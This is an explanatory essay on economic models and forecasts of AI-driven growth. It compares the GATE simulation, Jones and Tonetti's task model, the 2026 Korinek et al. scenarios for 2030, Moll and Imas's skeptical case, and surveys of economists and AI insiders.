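Erdil and Besiroglu argue that preventing explosive growth through regulation would usually require lasting cooperation between countries and control over many separate developers. Governments would have strong incentives to defect, and falling training costs would make developers harder to control. Still, they list the strength of the regulatory response among their main reasons for not being highly confident. They also think standard growth theory explains reasonably well why growth accelerated in the ancient past and has been steady in modern times, but they would find their argument persuasive even if it did not.

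Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) builds similar mechanisms into a simulation that anyone can run online with different parameters and policies. It combines models of how computing power and better algorithms advance AI, how that AI automates work, and how the economy grows as ideas become harder to find. Investment responds to the returns from automation, but adjustment costs slow it, so the economy cannot build an unlimited number of data centres at once.

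*GATE* differs from Jones and Tonetti's model mainly in what drives automation. Their model ties automation to a general stock of ideas, with a pace fitted to the past, while *GATE* ties it to AI development. A surge in computing power can therefore speed up automation in *GATE* even if nothing similar happened in the previous 70 years. This makes *GATE* better suited to studying the effects of a break with the past, but modelers still have to specify how computing power relates to the tasks AI can perform, and growth data from before AI contain no information about that relationship.

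### The pace of the remaining automation

The parameter that matters most for growth this century is how fast machines take over the tasks people still do. With the elasticity fixed at 0.3, moving from the private business calibration to the computer calibration raises growth in 2040 from about 2.2 percent to nearly 10 percent. The elasticity determines how much the remaining human tasks hold output back in the meantime. The share of tasks that machines can never do determines whether growth eventually explodes, but it has no visible effect for 75 years in the slower simulation.

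In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that forecasts by experts on the economics of AI differ mainly because the experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how quickly AI will progress. This is consistent with a dispute over how much weak links would limit growth. But the two disagreements are hard to separate, because one expert might count an AI system that still needs people for a tenth of all tasks as highly capable, and another might not.

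The pace of automation is easier to estimate from data than the last human tasks are to identify, but the estimates are not yet good. People still did about 19 percent of the tasks in private business in 2023, by ChatGPT's estimate. If machines take over 1.7 percent of those tasks a year, the share falls to 16 percent in a decade. At 4 percent a year, the starting pace in the computer calibration, it falls to about 13 percent. Telling slow growth from explosive growth this century would mean measuring that three-point gap with a method that might be wrong about the historical pace by a factor of two. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat their ChatGPT queries many times, which will show how consistent the answers are. Testing their accuracy would require comparing them with records of what machines and workers actually did in particular firms.

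## The 2026 growth scenarios and how far history enters them

Jones and Tonetti's forecast depends mainly on how fast machines take over the tasks that people still do. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes three speeds and calculates the effect of each on the US economy by 2030. Growth reaches 2.4 percent a year in the slowest scenario and 15.4 percent in the fastest. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that develops Claude. It presents the scenarios as illustrations, not predictions, and gives no probabilities.

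### From AI capability to output

In the model, a task is a kind of work, such as reviewing contracts, and firms perform each task many times. AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 percent of US workers. Its effect on total factor productivity is roughly

productivity gain = 0.6 × m × d × a.

Here 0.6 is labour's share of income, m is the share of people's work that AI can affect, d is the fraction of that work for which firms use it, and a is the resulting log gain in productivity. In the middle scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of the work, firms use it for 40 percent of that, and a is 0.45, which means the work done with AI becomes 57 percent more productive. The overall gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent.

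Output rises by more than productivity because automated work needs machines. When AI replaces a worker instead of assisting one, the wages for that work become income for the owners of capital, and the higher return attracts investment. In the fastest scenario, productivity in 2030 is 13 percent higher than it would be without AI and the capital stock is 56 percent larger, so output is 32 percent higher. Weak links hold output back less than in Jones and Tonetti's model because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 instead of 0.3.

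AI also speeds up research, but this has little effect by 2030. Even in the fastest scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI, because the research budget rises only in step with output and new ideas keep getting harder to find. In the model, ideas do not improve AI itself, so the model can't produce a singularity. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of the research effect is therefore probably too low, and that any self-improvement by AI has to enter as an assumption about a.

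### Three scenarios for 2030

All figures are for January 2030, and growth is over the previous twelve months.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's work that AI performs or assists | 0 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Growth of output, a year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Output above the path without AI | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
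| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, labour as a whole earns almost exactly what it would have earned without AI, because it receives 45 percent of income instead of 60 percent, but the economy is a third larger. Wages in cognitive occupations, however, are 11.5 percent lower than without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher, because the extra output increases demand for work that AI can't do.

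Growth of 15.4 percent is about half the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth, and it comes from a transition that has to end. The model's equations imply that AI's share of people's work rises from about 17 to 30 percent in 2029 alone. Only 62 percent of that work is cognitive, so automation could continue at that pace for only a few more years unless robots also took over physical work. Korinek and colleagues end their scenarios at 2030 largely because they leave out robotics.

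### Which numbers come from the past

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income before AI | 60% | Conventional US figure |
| Growth without AI | 2% a year | Postwar productivity growth and labour force projections |
| Returns parameter, φ | −2.1 | US research data |
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.5 | Chosen from published estimates, some of them above 1 |
| Extra capital for each 1 percent rise in its rental price | 3% | Half of a published long-run estimate |
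| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5, 0.25 or 0 | 0.5 matches 1987–2017; the others are assumptions |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50, 75 or 90% | Assumption; 50% resembles current chatbot use |
| Work AI performs or assists, mid-2026 | 1.4% | Records of Claude use and a survey of US firms |
| Work AI performs or assists, 2030 | 4, 12 or 30% | Assumption |
| Gain per use in 2030, a | 0.30, 0.45 or 0.80 | Assumption |

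The scenarios base most of the economy without AI on historical data, but the three speeds of change are assumptions. From the modest to the extreme scenario, the work AI can affect (m) rises by a factor of 2.5, firms' use of it (d) by 3, and the gain per use (a) by about 2.7. The formula multiplies the three, so the productivity gain is 20 times as large, while changing any one alone would at most triple it. The extreme scenario therefore requires AI to become more capable, more widely used and more productive at the same time.

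### Could any historical series rule out a scenario?

From mid-2026 to 2030, AI takes over about 0.4 percent of the remaining human work each year in the modest scenario, 2.4 percent in the substantial one and 8.6 percent in the extreme one, not counting new tasks for people. Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines took over 1.7 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, so the extreme scenario is about five times as fast as the past. That pace would be unusual but not impossible, because the historical figure describes machines that could each do only a few kinds of work.

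Investment is a harder constraint. The model starts with capital worth about 3.5 years of output, which depreciates by 5 percent a year. To build the extreme scenario's capital stock by January 2030, gross investment would have to average roughly three-quarters of US output from mid-2026. The substantial scenario would need nearly 40 percent, compared with about a quarter without AI. Even at the height of its boom, China invested less than half of its output.

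Korinek and colleagues do not impose such a limit. They argue that world markets can finance computing equipment and firms can build it within a year or two, so they assume that capital responds to higher returns more strongly than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. When they make capital one-third as responsive, output in the extreme scenario is 21 percent above the path without AI instead of 32 percent. Even then, investment would have to exceed half of output. Foreign savers could finance some of it, but firms would still have to produce the equipment.

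This arithmetic does not completely rule out 15 percent growth. In the extreme scenario, automated work costs 45 percent as much as the human work it replaces, at the usual price of capital, and most of that cost is for machines. If AI were much cheaper, the same automation would need much less investment. Slower investment might also delay the boom instead of preventing it. But of all the historical series, saving and investment come closest to ruling out the extreme scenario by 2030. The calculation does not use data on population or output since 10,000 BCE.

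Past growth rates provide weaker evidence. During the 1990s boom, US growth peaked at 4.7 percent in 1999. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle compares the extreme scenario with China's sustained growth over a quarter of a century. A large economy can therefore grow several times as fast as the United States does now, but China did so partly by adopting technology that richer countries already had.

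Korinek and colleagues conclude that present data do not exclude any of the three scenarios. Because the scenarios start from the same point, they diverge almost entirely after 2027. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains are rising, although other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

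### The case for 4 to 5 percent

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, answer "Probably not." They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing explosively and accept that a textbook growth model can produce double-digit growth once machines replace labour. But they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline.

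The scenarios start from how much richer people will be in 15 years. Growth of only 4.7 percent a year would make them twice as rich, even though doubling sounds like a great deal. Growth of 16.6 percent would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Faster growth would probably start gradually. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling output in 15 years would take about 6 percent a year for the remaining ten.

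This is a good check on forecasts of sustained growth, but it is less useful for a short boom. In the extreme scenario, growth passes 15 percent when output is only 40 percent higher than in mid-2026. Intuitions about plausible levels of wealth also come from the experience of steady growth, so someone in 1700 would have found a doubling of output every 20 years absurd.

Moll and Imas then list five assumptions that they think must all hold for double-digit growth. One is that AI automates work quickly across the whole economy, but firms have usually taken years to adopt a new technology and reorganise around it. The best reply is that growth can become very fast well before automation is complete. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, investment can enlarge the AI workforce much more easily than the human one, and growth in the *GATE* model can exceed 20 percent when AI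 has automated only about 30 percent of tasks. That is still far above the 1.4 percent of work in which firms use AI now. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) quotes *GATE*'s lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying that he does not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

Another assumption is that people keep spending heavily on what machines make. Moll and Imas point to messy jobs, services that people value because a person provides them, and scarce physical inputs as reasons this may not hold. Suppose people initially spend equal amounts on two kinds of goods, one growing by 30 percent a year and the other by 1 percent, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Output grows by about 14 percent in the first year but by less than 3 percent in the eleventh, because spending has shifted to the slow-growing goods. Output still doubles in ten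 years, an average of about 7 percent a year.

That example leaves out the strongest counterargument, that workers and machines would move to where they are scarce. People who lost cognitive jobs could produce more of the slow-growing goods, and the 34 percent rise in wages for other work in the extreme scenario would give firms a strong reason to automate that work too. How quickly they could automate it depends largely on robotics.

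Growth also requires buyers for the extra output and firms willing to invest in producing it. If income moves from workers to owners of capital who spend less of it, firms may sell less than they expected and cut investment. In an interview with Empiricrafting, *Alex Imas*, Imas discusses whether AI could even make growth negative. The usual reply is that saving can finance investment, and that governments and central banks can support spending when it doesn't. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9 percent of output would keep cognitive workers' income at the level it would have reached without AI, and everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off. But they do not model a shortage of demand, so their results don't rule one out.

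Forecasts of double-digit growth also assume that AI-driven cyberattacks will not destroy much economic value, which Moll and Imas think may prove wrong. But AI can strengthen defences as well, and a single attack lowers output once, without necessarily slowing growth afterwards. Attacks would have to destroy a further 4 percent or so of output every year to reduce growth from 15 percent to 10 percent. Fewer attacks could matter more if they made firms afraid to rely on AI.

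The last assumption is that AI makes technology advance explosively by automating research. Physical experiments and other work that AI can't speed up may prevent this. But growth reaches 15 percent in the extreme scenario almost entirely without faster research, and Trammell and Korinek likewise found that automating production alone can raise growth sharply. Growth could therefore reach double digits for a few years without a research boom, though keeping it that high for decades may require one.

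If double-digit growth required all five assumptions to hold, and each independently had a 60 percent chance, the probability of such growth would be only 8 percent. In practice the assumptions are related, since AI able to do most jobs could also do much of the work of research. The 4 to 5 percent figure is a judgement about a plausible level of income, not the result of a model, and Moll and Imas stress that the uncertainty is enormous.

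Moll has bet on his view, on terms reported in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked a combined $60,000 that US output per person will grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033, measured from its previous peak. Moll staked $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho $200,000. At those stakes, the bet favours the first group if the chance of such growth exceeds 20 percent. They would probably win under the extreme scenario.

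### AI insiders and economists

The published forecasts in Cunningham's collection differ widely. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Most forecasts from banks, official institutions and academics are between 0.1 and 3 points, while *GATE* projects about 30 under its default settings. Almost all AI insiders expect much more growth than economists do.

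The same formula explains much of this gap. Acemoglu assumes that AI can affect 20 percent of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, so AI automates 4.6 percent of all tasks. With savings of 27 percent on each task and a labour share of 0.6, productivity rises by about 0.7 percent in total. In the extreme scenario, AI does more than six times as much work, and the gain on each task is much larger. Automation goes further still in *GATE*, where investment in computing eventually lets AI automate most tasks.

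Profession alone does not determine which assumptions people make. The economist Korinek has co-written forecasts in which AI adds 2.8 and 18 percentage points to annual growth. The 18-point forecast assumes that AI can do all human work within 20 years. He also co-wrote the new scenarios, in which AI adds between 0.4 and 13.4 points.

Surveys show less disagreement than the collection. Karger and colleagues asked academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public to forecast US growth. The median forecast in every group, including AI company employees, was 2.5 percent a year. That is somewhat above official and private baselines of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. People who publish forecasts of 30 percent growth may therefore be unusual even among AI insiders.

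The Forecasting Research Institute's latest growth forecasts come from a survey it helped to run. Economists gave a 14 percent chance to extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, with AI surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Even in that scenario, they forecast growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050, with 55 percent of adults in the labour force, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). This is less growth than in the substantial scenario for 2030, although the AI is far more capable. The survey came out before METR found this autumn that AI research at Anthropic had accelerated.

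Growth estimates also depend on how researchers ask the question. In August, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save, but did not ask them to forecast growth. When they put each person's answers into their model, the median growth rate for 2030 was 5.3 percent, about twice the 2.5 percent that the public forecast directly in the other survey. Many people may not have worked out what their views on AI imply for growth, or they may expect obstacles that the model leaves out.

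### Starting beliefs and the reference period

Years of debate have done little to narrow the disagreement. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 89 highly accurate forecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the probability that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. They exchanged arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers, but the median forecaster's probability fell from 5 to 2.5 percent while the median AI expert's stayed at 25 percent. In a later project, 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent 20 to 80 hours studying the other side's arguments, and their views did not converge either.

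Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) attributes the disagreement to weak arguments and different starting beliefs. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so readers can keep the view they already held. The essay finds that people still make the same arguments about bottlenecks and slow adoption three years after Clancy and Besiroglu debated, in *The Great Inflection?*, whether AI would cause explosive growth.

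Starting beliefs can't be the whole explanation, because the two groups also disagreed about how strong the arguments were. The forecasters' change from 5 to 2.5 percent roughly halved their odds. If the AI experts had given the same arguments the same weight, their probability would have fallen from 25 to about 14 percent.

People start with different beliefs partly because they use different periods of history for comparison. US income per person has grown steadily for the past 150 years, and against that record a large increase in growth would be unprecedented. But over the past 10,000 years, growth rose from a few hundredths of a percent a year to about 3 percent, which makes the steady growth of the last 150 years look unusual.

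In an illustrative example, two people estimate the chance that growth will jump to a much higher rate within a century. One uses the 150-year record and starts at 2 percent. The other uses the longer record and starts at 30 percent, roughly what two past jumps imply if the chance of a jump depends on how often output doubles. Both then see the same evidence about AI, which is three times as likely if a jump is coming as if it is not, so by Bayes' rule each multiplies their odds by three.

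| Reference period | Starting probability | After the evidence | Evidence needed to reach 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 years | 2% | 6% | 49 times as likely if a jump is coming |
| 10,000 years | 30% | 56% | 2.3 times as likely |

Both people have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet the gap between their estimates has grown from 28 to 50 percentage points. Much stronger evidence would eventually make the estimates converge.

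The longer record gives a higher starting probability when the forecaster counts doublings. A forecaster who counts calendar years instead gets less than 2 percent from the same two jumps, almost the same as the estimate from 150 years of steady growth.
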